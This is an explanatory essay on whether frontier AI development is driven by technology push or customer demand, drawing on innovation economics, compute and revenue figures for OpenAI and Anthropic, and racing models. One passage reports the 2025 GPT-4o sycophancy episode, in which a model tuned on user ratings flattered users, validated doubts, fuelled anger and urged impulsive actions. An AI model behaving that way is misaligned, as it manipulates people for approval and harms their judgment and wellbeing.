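# Is frontier AI development driven by supply or by demand, and what does the answer mean for safety?

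## Technology push, demand pull and safety incentives: what the question means

Technology push and demand pull are two explanations of why new technologies appear. In the push account, advances in science and engineering start an innovation and steer it, and buyers come later. In the pull account, buyers want something and will pay for it, so inventors look for a way to supply it. Economists have argued over the two since the 1960s. The same question now arises for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of ability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The answer may matter for safety, because a company that depends on its customers has different reasons to be careful from one that depends on its investors or watches its rivals.

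High-fructose corn syrup, a common sweetener in American soft drinks, is an example of push. Chidamber and Kon (1993), in *A Research Retrospective of Innovation Inception and Success*, summarise a case history that used records from 1932 to 1972 to trace the syrup to medical research on cell metabolism, done with no product in view. The tamper-resistant pill bottle is closer to pull, because buyers rejected the existing product before its maker changed it. In 1982 seven people died after taking contaminated capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, and the brand's market share fell from 35% to 5%. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, report that the share recovered to 24% after the maker changed the packaging and gave out coupons for free Tylenol.

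AI may be a general-purpose technology, a class of technology in which push and pull are especially hard to separate. A general-purpose technology is one that many industries use, that keeps improving, and that makes further invention in those industries more worthwhile. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) includes steam engines, electricity, semiconductors and the Internet among its historical examples. Industries that build their own products or methods on such a technology are called its application sectors. Improvements in the technology make improvements in its application sectors more valuable, and vice versa. Economists have also modelled this relation formally. Because of it, the same advance can look like push to a factory that has just received electric motors and like pull to the power company that supplies the factory.

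### Ideas, money and the decision to release

Calling an industry "supply-pushed" can mean that its ideas come from laboratories rather than users, that investors rather than customers fund the work, or that companies decide when to release products without waiting for buyers to ask for them.

In the older literature, push and pull are mostly about ideas and incentives. In *Demand-pull, technology-push, and the direction of technological change*, Hötte (2023) says that demand pull treats users and customers as the source of ideas, while technology push builds on research inside and outside the firm. *Technology Push and Demand Pull Perspectives in Innovation Studies*, a review of the most influential articles on the subject, also distinguishes sources outside the firm from skills that the firm has built up itself. Tracing an idea to its source is hard. Chidamber and Kon quote a British team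 from 1972 whose members gave one another the same facts about an innovation and got different answers about where it had come from. In Chidamber and Kon's own survey of the debate, the usual evidence for push includes microelectronics, because its markets were immature when it began, but the usual evidence for pull includes the transistor, on which microelectronics rests, because AT&T is supposed to have wanted smaller and more efficient telephone switches.

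An idea can come from technology push even when the revenue comes from something close to demand pull. The science behind corn syrup came from medical biology, but the syrup gave American industrial buyers a cheaper domestic substitute for sugar. A company can also run for years on investors' capital or the profits of an older business. Its current customers then have less power over it, because they can't end the project by leaving.

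Developers can also time releases in response to rivals. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) examined a sample of 30 frontier model versions, 8 of them from Anthropic, the leading developer in the data. Anthropic's median release came one week after a rival's frontier release. Customer requests don't follow competitors' release schedules, so such a short gap suggests rivalry. Customer demand may still play a part, because a developer may respond to a rival within a week to keep its customers from leaving.

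A frontier developer could therefore get its ideas from its own researchers and most of its money from paying users, and set its release dates in response to competitors. Whether such a company is driven by supply or demand depends on whether the question is about ideas, money or timing. The answer also depends on the level of analysis. Chidamber and Kon found that surveys of individual projects tended to favour demand pull, while long histories and national statistics tended to favour technology push, and they suspected that the choice of method produced much of the disagreement.

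### Present demand and expected demand

Investors pay for a data centre because they expect someone to buy what it produces. It is hard to say whether that expectation counts as demand. Present demand means what customers buy now, while expected demand means sales or other rewards that investors believe will come later.

If every hoped-for sale counts as demand, the demand-pull argument cannot be refuted, because companies innovate to make money and so always hope to sell the result. Chidamber and Kon therefore say that the argument "borders on being tautological". The complaint goes back to critics of Schmookler, the economist whose patent studies in the 1960s became the main support for demand pull. The leading critics, Mowery and Rosenberg, objected in *The influence of market demand upon innovation* (1979) that the demand-pull studies had confused market demand with human wants, which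 have no limit. Chidamber and Kon report that Mowery and Rosenberg proposed a stricter test, which requires showing that the demand curve facing the firm has shifted.

A demand curve shows how much buyers would buy at each price. If an AI service halves its price and use doubles, buyers may simply have moved along the same curve, in which case the growth began with whoever cut the cost. If use doubles at the old price, the curve itself has shifted, which is some evidence of demand pull.

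The strict test has its own bias, towards technology push. Teubal and Twiss (1979) pointed out in *On User Needs and Need Determination* that new products come before their markets and before any demand curve for them. On their account, an innovation meets a looser kind of need, which no market has yet expressed. Requiring a shift in an existing demand curve therefore makes almost everything really new count as push by definition, which is no better than a definition that makes everything count as pull.

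It is sensible to treat expected demand separately from both push and pull, and to ask what the expectation is based on. A signed contract for next year's computing power is close to present demand. A forecast that some unnamed industry will one day pay for a more capable model is much closer to push, because the belief is the funder's and no buyer has confirmed it. Some of the rewards that AI investors talk about, such as the lasting advantage of being first to build a system that surpasses human experts, do not depend on any particular customer.

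### Three views and what each predicts

The supply view is that technical progress and plentiful capital push frontier AI ahead of what customers ask for. The customer view is that people and businesses want what the models do, and their spending pulls the industry along. The feedback and prize view is that push and pull strengthen each other, and that developers also compete for a future reward much larger than today's sales.

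The feedback part of that last view dates back to at least 1986, when Kline and Rosenberg argued in *An Overview of Innovation* that models of innovation as a smooth line from one stage to the next misstate its causes. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) also treats push and pull as interacting influences, and cites work on the history of computing that ties them to different phases of development. The idea of a prize comes from the economics of races. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models developers who compete for commercial leadership at the end of a period of rapid progress. In this model, the final reward does not depend on what customers pay along the way.

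The views lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can observe.

| Evidence | Supply view | Customer view | Feedback and prize view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | Research and construction come first, orders later | Orders, waiting lists and complaints come first | Investment and orders rise by turns, and developers answer rivals' moves |
| Prices | Sellers discount or give access away while they look for uses | Prices hold or rise as buyers compete for scarce supply | Sellers accept losses now to keep a place in the contest |
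| Unused capacity | Chips stand idle between construction and sale | Capacity fills with customers' work, and sellers ration access | Developers turn spare chips over to research |
| Product design | A general model comes first, and its maker then searches for uses | Products answer known tasks of known buyers | Makers revise general models after watching people use them, and favour skills that speed up AI research |

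None of these is decisive alone. The sequence of events depends on how far back one looks. One review that Chidamber and Kon discuss put the lag between a piece of technical information and its use in an innovation at eight to fifteen years, so a study that covers two or three years will include the customer's order but not the science that preceded it. Falling prices fit the supply view, but prices also fall when costs drop in a market with strong demand, so a price means little without the quantity sold.

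Capacity is the most misleading of the four. Gan divides a developer's computing power among inference (running finished models to answer requests), research to make models more capable, and safety research, all of which use the same chips. A developer with too few customers can use its spare chips for experiments, and its data centres will look just as busy from outside. The baseline in Gan's model gives half of all computing power to capability research and 5% to safety, which leaves 45% for customers. These figures are scenario assumptions, not measurements, but they show why a full data centre is weak evidence of customer demand unless one knows what is running in it.

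### How push could affect safety

The worry about supply-driven AI is that it intensifies racing, brings products to market too early, and weakens the pressure that customers and courts normally put on sellers of unsafe goods.

Racing here means that developers speed up because their rivals do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do a wide range of mental work at or above human level. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first, and under that assumption each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter. The link between supply push and racing is an inference from such models,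 not a result in them. The reasoning is roughly that a developer that depends on current sales loses revenue when it moves chips from serving customers to research, while one funded by investors' hopes of a future prize loses less and has more to gain by arriving first. This inference is weakened by the fact that customers can also cause a race, if they switch quickly to whichever AI model is currently best.

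Deployment is premature when waiting and testing more would have had higher expected value for society. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each of which can release a possibly unsafe product immediately or test it for another period. A first-mover advantage, the lasting gain in users, data or market share from releasing before rivals, can lead both to release immediately even though they would earn more together by waiting. This race to the bottom can even happen purely because each firm expects the other to release. The model also allows the opposite mistake, in which a firm holds back to learn about the risks from its rival's launch. The first-mover advantage in the model comes in large part from customers, who supply data through use and find it hard to switch. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield,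 2019) cautioned that this advantage may be weak or absent in AI, since latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes.

The remaining claim is about product-safety feedback, the process by which a seller whose products are harmful or unreliable loses customers, money or legal freedom and so makes them safer. Tylenol is the textbook case. Polinsky and Shavell add the example of Audi, whose American car sales fell by 69% in the 1980s after reports that its cars accelerated on their own. A government study later blamed the drivers, so customers react to the risk they perceive, which may differ from the real one. Regulation and liability (the duty to pay for harm done) also push sellers to make products safer. Lost sales create little incentive when harm is rare, delayed or hard to trace to the product, and no incentive to protect people who were never customers. Economists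 call harm to people outside the transaction an externality.

Askell and colleagues, writing from OpenAI, applied this reasoning to AI and concluded that the usual incentives exist but appear weaker than in other industries, partly because buyers cannot judge how safe a complex model is. Legal incentives are also unsettled. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, would have US states designate frontier AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Supply push would weaken market pressure further if investors' money let a developer keep operating after losing customers over a safety failure. Polinsky and Shavell give a reason to doubt that market pressure on AI developers is weak, since they expect it to be strongest for widely sold products, which journalists and regulators watch closely.

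All of this assumes that customers want safe products, but sometimes they want the harmful feature itself. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) studied AI that flatters its users and takes their side. It found that people clearly prefer unconditional validation, even though such AI can worsen their judgment and behaviour. OpenAI faced this problem after it updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had thought the new version slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in trials had rated it well. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the fault to too much weight on short-term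 feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other users complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after launch. Customers helped to correct a fault they had helped to cause, and the correction was quick because anyone could see the flattery in the chatbot's answers.

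## The view that technical progress and capital push frontier AI

The first argument for the supply view is that researchers learned how to make language models steadily better several years before anyone knew what most people would do with them. Donors and investors paid for the work in the meantime. A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of a text and can then write, answer questions or produce computer code. Its developer can train it without first choosing among those uses, so the work can begin without a customer.

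### Scaling laws as a reason to invest

Scaling laws describe the regular fall in a model's prediction error as its developer adds data and computing power ("compute"). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, set them out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They trained many models of different sizes and recorded the loss of each, a measure of error that is high when the model gives a low probability to the text that actually comes next. When they increased the compute and chose the size of the model to suit it, the loss followed a simple curve:

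L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the compute and C₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about 11%. Progress on this curve is slow and expensive, but predictable.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected the earlier guidance on how to divide compute between model size and training text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They modelled the loss as a fixed floor plus two terms, one that shrinks as the model gains parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and one that shrinks as it trains on more text. Their fit implied that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. To check this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, which outperformed an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters trained with the same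 compute.

With formulas like these a developer can train small models cheaply, fit the curve and read off the loss of a model that would cost far more. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) describes forecasts of some of that model's performance from runs with no more than a thousandth of its compute. Compute also converts into money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this equation:

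cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Suppose a training run needs 10^25 arithmetic operations, each chip can do about 10^15 a second but achieves a quarter of that, and an hour on one chip costs $2. The run then costs about $22 million. The chip speed, utilisation and price are close to what Denain and Wu assume.

None of these formulas includes a term for users or tasks. A developer can budget for the next model, and an investor can estimate how much lower its loss will be, before either consults customers. This is the best reason to think that frontier AI can advance on technical knowledge and capital alone.

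However, the formulas do not predict what the lower loss will be useful for. The GPT-4 report warned that some abilities remained hard to forecast, and scaling laws for prediction error cover only part of modern training, which also includes practice on tasks that the developer selects. An investor must therefore also believe that better prediction will lead to abilities that somebody will pay for, which is a very vague form of expected demand.

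### How ChatGPT came about

OpenAI had no product when it started. *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the company grew out of a 2015 dinner where guests worried that Google, which had just bought DeepMind, might monopolise AGI. They set up a non-profit laboratory as a rival, and donors pledged $1 billion, although tax records show that only a fraction arrived. Training cost much more than the founders had expected, so they added a for-profit arm that could take investment. By January 2023, Microsoft had committed $13 billion.

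Customers provided very little of OpenAI's money in those years. Documents that Kahn saw projected revenue of just under $30 million for 2022 and spending of $416 million on computing and data, or about $14 for every dollar of sales. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, one of the most powerful language models in the world, but most of its money still came from backers who expected results later.

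The chatbot began as a way to improve the models. GPT-3 often failed to produce what users wanted, and one team thought that conversation would supply constant feedback for training. They started building it in early 2022. Test users were lukewarm because they didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then turned to chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data for them. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that OpenAI released the general chatbot after all "almost as a Hail Mary". He also told Forbes that none of the staff had liked it much (quoted in Willison, 2025).

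OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT on 30 November as a free "research preview" and said it wanted to get feedback and learn about the system's strengths and weaknesses. Some employees bet on how many people would try it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), but the number passed a million within five days. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

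So no customer ordered ChatGPT, and the people closest to it badly underestimated demand. But supply was not the only driver. The team was working on a real complaint from GPT-3 users, that the model was hard to direct. According to Forbes, OpenAI reversed its decision to shelve the chatbot partly because tools such as Stable Diffusion, another company's image generator, had caused a surge of activity in AI. OpenAI was also raising money at the time, though it told Kahn that the timing was a coincidence. Most of this testimony comes from people recalling the launch after its great success, which may make it sound more accidental than it was. The betting pool is better evidence because people made their guesses before anyone knew the result.

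### Demand that buyers cannot yet describe

The economist Paul Geroski gave a general explanation for cases like this in *The Evolution of New Markets* (2003). He argued that buyers cannot ask for a product they cannot yet imagine. They may want something broad, such as easier access to information, but they can't say which features they need or what they would pay, so they give inventors little guidance. Radically new markets therefore tend to start from supply. Engineers pursue what the technology makes possible, many firms enter with different versions, and buyers learn what they want by trying them. Demand becomes clear enough to steer further work only when one version becomes the accepted standard.

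ChatGPT's test users fit this description closely, since they could not say what the product was for even with it in front of them. Kahn reports that within 24 hours of the public launch, people were using it to fix computer code, write recipes, ask medical questions and do homework. It is hard to imagine a buyer specifying a product for all four uses.

Geroski's critics can fairly reply that demand for these things existed before the product, because people were already paying for them in other forms. They hired programmers and tutors, and Google earned $120 billion from search in the first nine months of 2022. But the existing demand for search or tuition did not determine whether OpenAI would build one chatbot that did both, or when it would release it. The company's researchers and executives made those choices, so Geroski's main point still holds.

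Geroski's argument has less force once a market is established. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations* (Agarwal and Bayus, 2002) examined when sales took off for a sample of products introduced in the United States over 150 years. The usual supply-side explanation for takeoff was falling prices. Agarwal and Bayus argued that the supply and demand curves both shift outwards. The first commercial versions are primitive, but as more firms enter, quality improves and buyers think better of the product. If AI follows that pattern, push explains how the market for chatbots began but not why it kept growing. Chatbot makers can now learn from the habits and complaints of around a billion users.

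If suppliers choose what to build, they may build things the public does not especially need. Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, makes this complaint about AI in *Mind the Gap*. He cites research that the Royal Society carried out with the polling firm Ipsos MORI in 2017. People in Britain said they wanted AI to help with health, education, security and social care, and that they were not interested in AI-generated art. Eight years later, Lawrence writes, AI had made remarkable progress at imitating human creativity, while the needs people had named remained unmet.

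His explanation is that companies invest in research, turn it into products, and put the profits back into research. This cycle favours whatever brings a clear financial return, so it tends to neglect public needs whose value is hard to measure or charge for. He compares the result to two failed British computer projects. Horizon, a faulty system for post offices, led to wrongful prosecutions of the people who ran the branches, and the Lorenzo project for the health service was cancelled. In his view, both failed because the people who commissioned them did not understand the work the systems were supposed to support. He would rather developers worked with the people who face a problem, as the group Data Science Africa does with farmers and medical centres.

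Lawrence shows a gap between what innovators supply and what society wants, but this does not establish that supply drives the industry. The cycle he describes runs on profit, so it needs paying customers. A company could build exactly what those customers want and still neglect social care, because the people who need it often have little money to spend on software. Mowery and Rosenberg drew this same distinction between human wants and market demand.

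The 2017 answers are also a poor guide to what people would do once the products existed, as Geroski would have expected of answers about an unfamiliar product. Many people have since enjoyed making pictures with AI, whatever the public said in advance. People also brought medical questions and homework to ChatGPT on its first day, so it's too strong to say that AI has done nothing for health or education. Their use of it doesn't show whether ChatGPT's answers helped them.

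### How developers divide their compute

The accounts of ChatGPT's origins cover one company in one year. A broader test is how developers divide their chips between inference and R&D (here, experiments and model training). If technical ambition drives the industry, R&D should use a large share of the chips.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's computing power and finances, estimated that OpenAI spent more on R&D compute than on inference in 2024, about $5 billion compared with $1.8 billion. These figures come from documents shown to investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. They also leave out the cost of running OpenAI's models inside Microsoft's own products.

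The balance then changed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. It also estimates how much compute was available to five American developers at the end of 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. Much less is known about how each developer divides its compute. Most of the table's last column comes from the methodology, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

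| Developer | Compute at end of 2025, in H100 equivalents | 90% range | R&D and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | About half each in 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | R&D perhaps around 1 million, on weak evidence |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Most of 2025 compute spending went to R&D |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | No split given |
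| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | No 2025 split given; R&D probably the larger part in 2024 |

In 2025, the three developers for which there is any evidence used about half of their compute or more for R&D, which is a lot for companies with so many users. The figure for Google DeepMind deserves little weight, since Epoch AI inferred it partly from a line in the accounts of Google's parent company that also covers legal and charitable costs.

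The trend in OpenAI's compute spending supports the supply view less than the level does. Its total compute bill rose from about $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025. R&D accounted for about $8 billion of the 2025 bill, which leaves roughly $8 billion for inference. R&D compute spending grew by about $3 billion and inference spending by more than $6 billion, so about two thirds of the increase went to running finished models, mostly for customers. This calculation is rough and combines figures from different sources. Including Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models would raise customers' share further. Epoch AI thinks this use might require up to a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet provides. At that upper end, R&D would account for about 40% of the combined total.

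A more basic objection to using R&D shares at all is that research and development comes before the sales it leads to, whatever the reason for doing it. A high R&D share shows that a company is spending ahead of sales, whether it is answering a known demand or hoping to create a new one. A drug company, for example, may spend ten years and most of its money on a diabetes treatment that patients already want.

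Fast growth makes R&D spending look larger relative to revenue than it is. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, about 135% of that year's revenue of $3.7 billion. Its revenue in 2025 was $13.07 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter article that cites leaked accounts. The 2024 spending was less than 40% of the 2025 revenue it helped to produce. An investor who had foreseen that revenue would have considered the spending quite an ordinary investment.

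The purpose of the research matters more than its cost. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI, found that the final training runs of released models made up only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. The rest went on experiments, basic research, producing artificial training data and models that the company never released. The share for final training runs was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers. Most R&D compute therefore goes on finding out what works, which fits a picture of researchers exploring a technology. But MiniMax also provides evidence for the role of demand, because its Hailuo video models brought in about a third of its revenue and took about 40% of the compute for its final training runs. Denain and Wu remark that training spending tends to follow a model's commercial importance.

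Push and pull are easier to tell apart by looking at where the money comes from. OpenAI's R&D expenses in 2025, including staff, were $19 billion, more than its entire revenue, so current sales could not have paid for that research. Its total costs were $34 billion. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs can draw on their parent companies' advertising profits, so their budgets do not depend on selling AI either. Anthropic was in OpenAI's position in 2025, with a projected loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI.

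By 2026 it was hard to describe Anthropic as dependent on investors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, nearly twice the compute and infrastructure expense. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that the company had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in those six months and still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. Supply could still explain the direction of the work, because Mowshowitz also reads the filing as a plan to have AI speed up the development of AI, which customers did not ask for.

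The first Colossus data centre, near Memphis, is an odd mixture of supply and demand. The AI developer xAI built it for its own models, before it had enough customers to use it all. SpaceX then acquired xAI, which became SpaceXAI, and in May 2026 agreed to rent the whole site to Anthropic, a competitor with more customers. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for the site and part of a second one.

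### What the supply view implies for safety

If the supply view is right, developers will often release a product without knowing what it is for, and so without knowing what to test. A car seat maker knows to run crash tests, but OpenAI expected the public to discover what its chatbot could be used for. It released a free preview with the stated aim of learning the product's weaknesses, so ordinary users did part of the testing. According to the account Willison quotes, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not realise that the launch had happened. A company that expects a small experiment will prepare for one, and OpenAI's expectation was too low by a factor of ten.

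Customers would also have little power to slow such a developer down. In 2022 a boycott by all of OpenAI's customers would have cost it less than $30 million, a small sum compared with its spending. Even in 2025, losing some customers might have sped up its research. Suppose a safety scandal had driven away a tenth of OpenAI's use. With half of its compute on inference, that would have freed about 5% of its chips. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its chips under long contracts, so it could not easily have returned them. As long as investors kept paying the rent, the company could have used those chips for research on more capable models. This argument is an inference from the sources' figures that none of them makes, and it would fail if the same scandal led investors to stop funding the company.

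Investors and suppliers of computing power would have much more influence. Close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors, so Microsoft could in principle set safety conditions that no group of users could enforce. However, Microsoft has a commercial interest in OpenAI's growth and may not want to set them.

One safety advantage of a supply-driven industry is that its inputs are visible in advance. Large training runs need chips, power and money months ahead, and regulators can use training compute to decide which models deserve attention before anyone has used them. Scaling laws help with the timing, but they forecast prediction error rather than specific dangers, so someone still has to test what the finished model can do.

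## The view that customers pull frontier AI

A company has reason to develop a product when it expects the sales to exceed the cost of developing and supplying it. If AI developers follow this rule, customers can steer the industry without ordering any particular invention, because the work goes wherever people seem most willing to pay. For a developer, the rule looks like this:

expected profit = what customers will pay − cost of running the models for them − cost of developing the models

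Running costs rise with use, but the development cost is the same whether a model has a thousand users or a billion. A bigger market therefore justifies a more expensive model and a larger research budget.

Anthropic's results for the first half of 2026 fit the rule fairly well. Its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, shows revenue of $16.3 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the cost of serving customers as $2.4 billion and computing costs for research as $9.7 billion, so revenue covered both with about $4 billion to spare. The research figure may be too high, since EconoTimes gave $8.9 billion for all of the company's compute and infrastructure, but a lower cost would strengthen the case. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports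 that salaries and other expenses turned the surplus into an operating loss of $693 million, which is small for a company whose sales had grown fourteenfold in a year.

### Revenue and customers

Most news about AI companies' sales uses annualized revenue, also called a run rate. It projects sales from a short period over a whole year, so it is not money that the company has received. Willison (2026) quotes a Reuters Breakingviews description of Anthropic's formula, which came from an unnamed source:

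annualized revenue = 13 × sales of metered use in the last 28 days + 12 × monthly subscription sales

If metered use brought in $5 billion over 28 days and subscriptions $1 billion a month, annualized revenue would be $77 billion. If customers then halved their metered use, the company would earn over $30 billion less than that in a year. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI also adds subscriptions to a projection of recent use, but Fortune (2026) cautions that the two companies may calculate their figures differently.

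We can compare the projections for Anthropic with its actual revenue using the S-1 and earlier leaks. The latest projection is in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic's revenue | Revenue × 4 | Annualized revenue reported around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $19 billion | $30 billion (end of quarter) |
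| Second | $11.6 billion | $46 billion | $47 billion (May) |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $68 billion | $81 billion (November) |

Annualized revenue is much higher than actual revenue when sales are rising fast, because it uses only the most recent weeks. Actual revenue still grew twelvefold between the third quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026. Growth has slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

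OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's expectations. Revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters.

Chatbots have around a billion users, but revenue depends heavily on a much smaller group. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. By the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had spent more than $10 million. Rijo also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that a group of existing customers now spends about nine times what the same group spent earlier,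 usually a year before. These customers have already tried the product, so their spending is better evidence of demand than a rush of new sign-ups.

The growth also comes close to passing Mowery and Rosenberg's strict test, which requires a shift in the demand curve. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, or 52% more than in the second quarter. The cuts therefore lowered prices by only about 3% on average. A 3% discount could hardly have led customers to buy half as much again, so the demand curve itself must have shifted. However, Anthropic released new models over the same period, and a better product can also shift the demand curve, so the calculation doesn't rule out technical progress as the cause of the growth.

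### Rationing and sold-out capacity

When customers want more than a seller can provide at the current price, the seller can raise the price or limit how much each customer gets. AI developers have often set limits. Anthropic, for example, cut users' quotas at peak hours and offered incentives to use its models at quieter times. The newsletter FutureParty describes Anthropic as "in ration mode" for its programming tool, Claude Code. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* adds that the limits frustrated many customers.

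Anthropic has also paid a premium to get more chips, which it would not have done if it had chips to spare. It spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. About half went on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. This was the main reason the company went from an operating profit to a loss of $567 million.

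Companies that rent out chips describe the same shortage. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes the chief executive of CoreWeave, one of these companies, as saying it is "largely sold out through 2027". Rents for CoreWeave's older chips rose by 30% to 50% in one quarter, although computer hardware normally gets cheaper as it ages. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and renewed expiring contracts at 20% higher prices.

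These companies have an interest in describing their product as scarce, though higher rents are harder to fake than optimistic statements. A bigger problem is that the main buyers are often AI developers, which use rented chips for research as well as for customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) names Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause of the tight market and of a roughly 30% rise in chip rents earlier in the year. Usage limits are better evidence of customer demand than sold-out data centres because they apply directly to customers. Even so, a developer could relax its limits by reserving fewer chips for research.

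### Epoch AI's comparison of demand and capacity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) tries to measure whether demand is outgrowing capacity, using tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model reads and writes, as its unit. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) names Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla as the researchers and describes newsletters of this kind as informal analyses that express their authors' own views.

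Emberson and Sevilla started with the supply of chips. They took Nvidia's two main recent types, about 3.4 million chips at the end of 2025 and roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power, and imagined that all of them ran one model, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.6. A rack of 72 chips answers many requests at once. It has to do arithmetic and also move data in and out of memory, and it can do both at the same time, so the slower of the two sets the pace. For B requests, each with 8,000 tokens to read and 1,000 to write, one type of rack needs roughly this many milliseconds:

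time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The first expression is the time for arithmetic, and the second is the time for moving data. The 869 is mostly the time needed to read the whole model from memory once for every token produced. Below about 870 requests, each extra request adds little time, so it is worth filling the rack. Above that number, arithmetic limits the speed, and the rack produces about 670,000 tokens a second.

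Real racks are less efficient, and after fitting their formula to 111 test runs, Emberson and Sevilla lowered the estimate to 400,000 tokens a second. At that rate, the world's chips could together write about 20 billion tokens a second for short requests like these, but only 500 million for requests with 128,000 tokens to read, which are closer to a long programming session. They expect capacity to grow about 3.4-fold a year.

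Demand was harder to measure. Google said it processed 1.2 billion tokens a second, and the research publisher Exponential View put the total for all providers at about 5 billion. Both counts had been growing about tenfold a year. If tokens processed grow tenfold while capacity grows 3.4 times, the share of capacity in use nearly triples every year. A later estimate, listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, put the growth in capacity for running AI agents at 4.6 times in a year, faster than the earlier forecast but well short of tenfold.

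The growth rates alone do not explain a shortage in 2026, because the chips started with a lot of spare capacity. Models read most of the 5 billion tokens rather than writing them. If they read eight tokens for every one they write, as Emberson and Sevilla assume for Google, they were writing about 550 million tokens a second, compared with a capacity of 20 billion. That gap would take about three years to close.

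The case for a shortage depends on long requests. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that if all the software engineers who use AI every day used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple, those engineers alone would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. For the longest requests, the chips could supply only 500 million.

Token counts also include output that nobody asked for. A large part of Google's total probably comes from the AI summaries it adds to search results, which someone looking for a train timetable may not want. The price of metered access also fell over the period, so some of the growth is movement along the demand curve. Emberson and Sevilla acknowledge the effect of prices and say their estimates are highly uncertain.

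### The turn to coding agents

Programming is the clearest case of customers influencing what AI developers build. A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps, such as reading the existing code, changing it and running tests. Epoch AI found that demand for frontier models grew very rapidly in early 2026, particularly for coding and for agents. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months.

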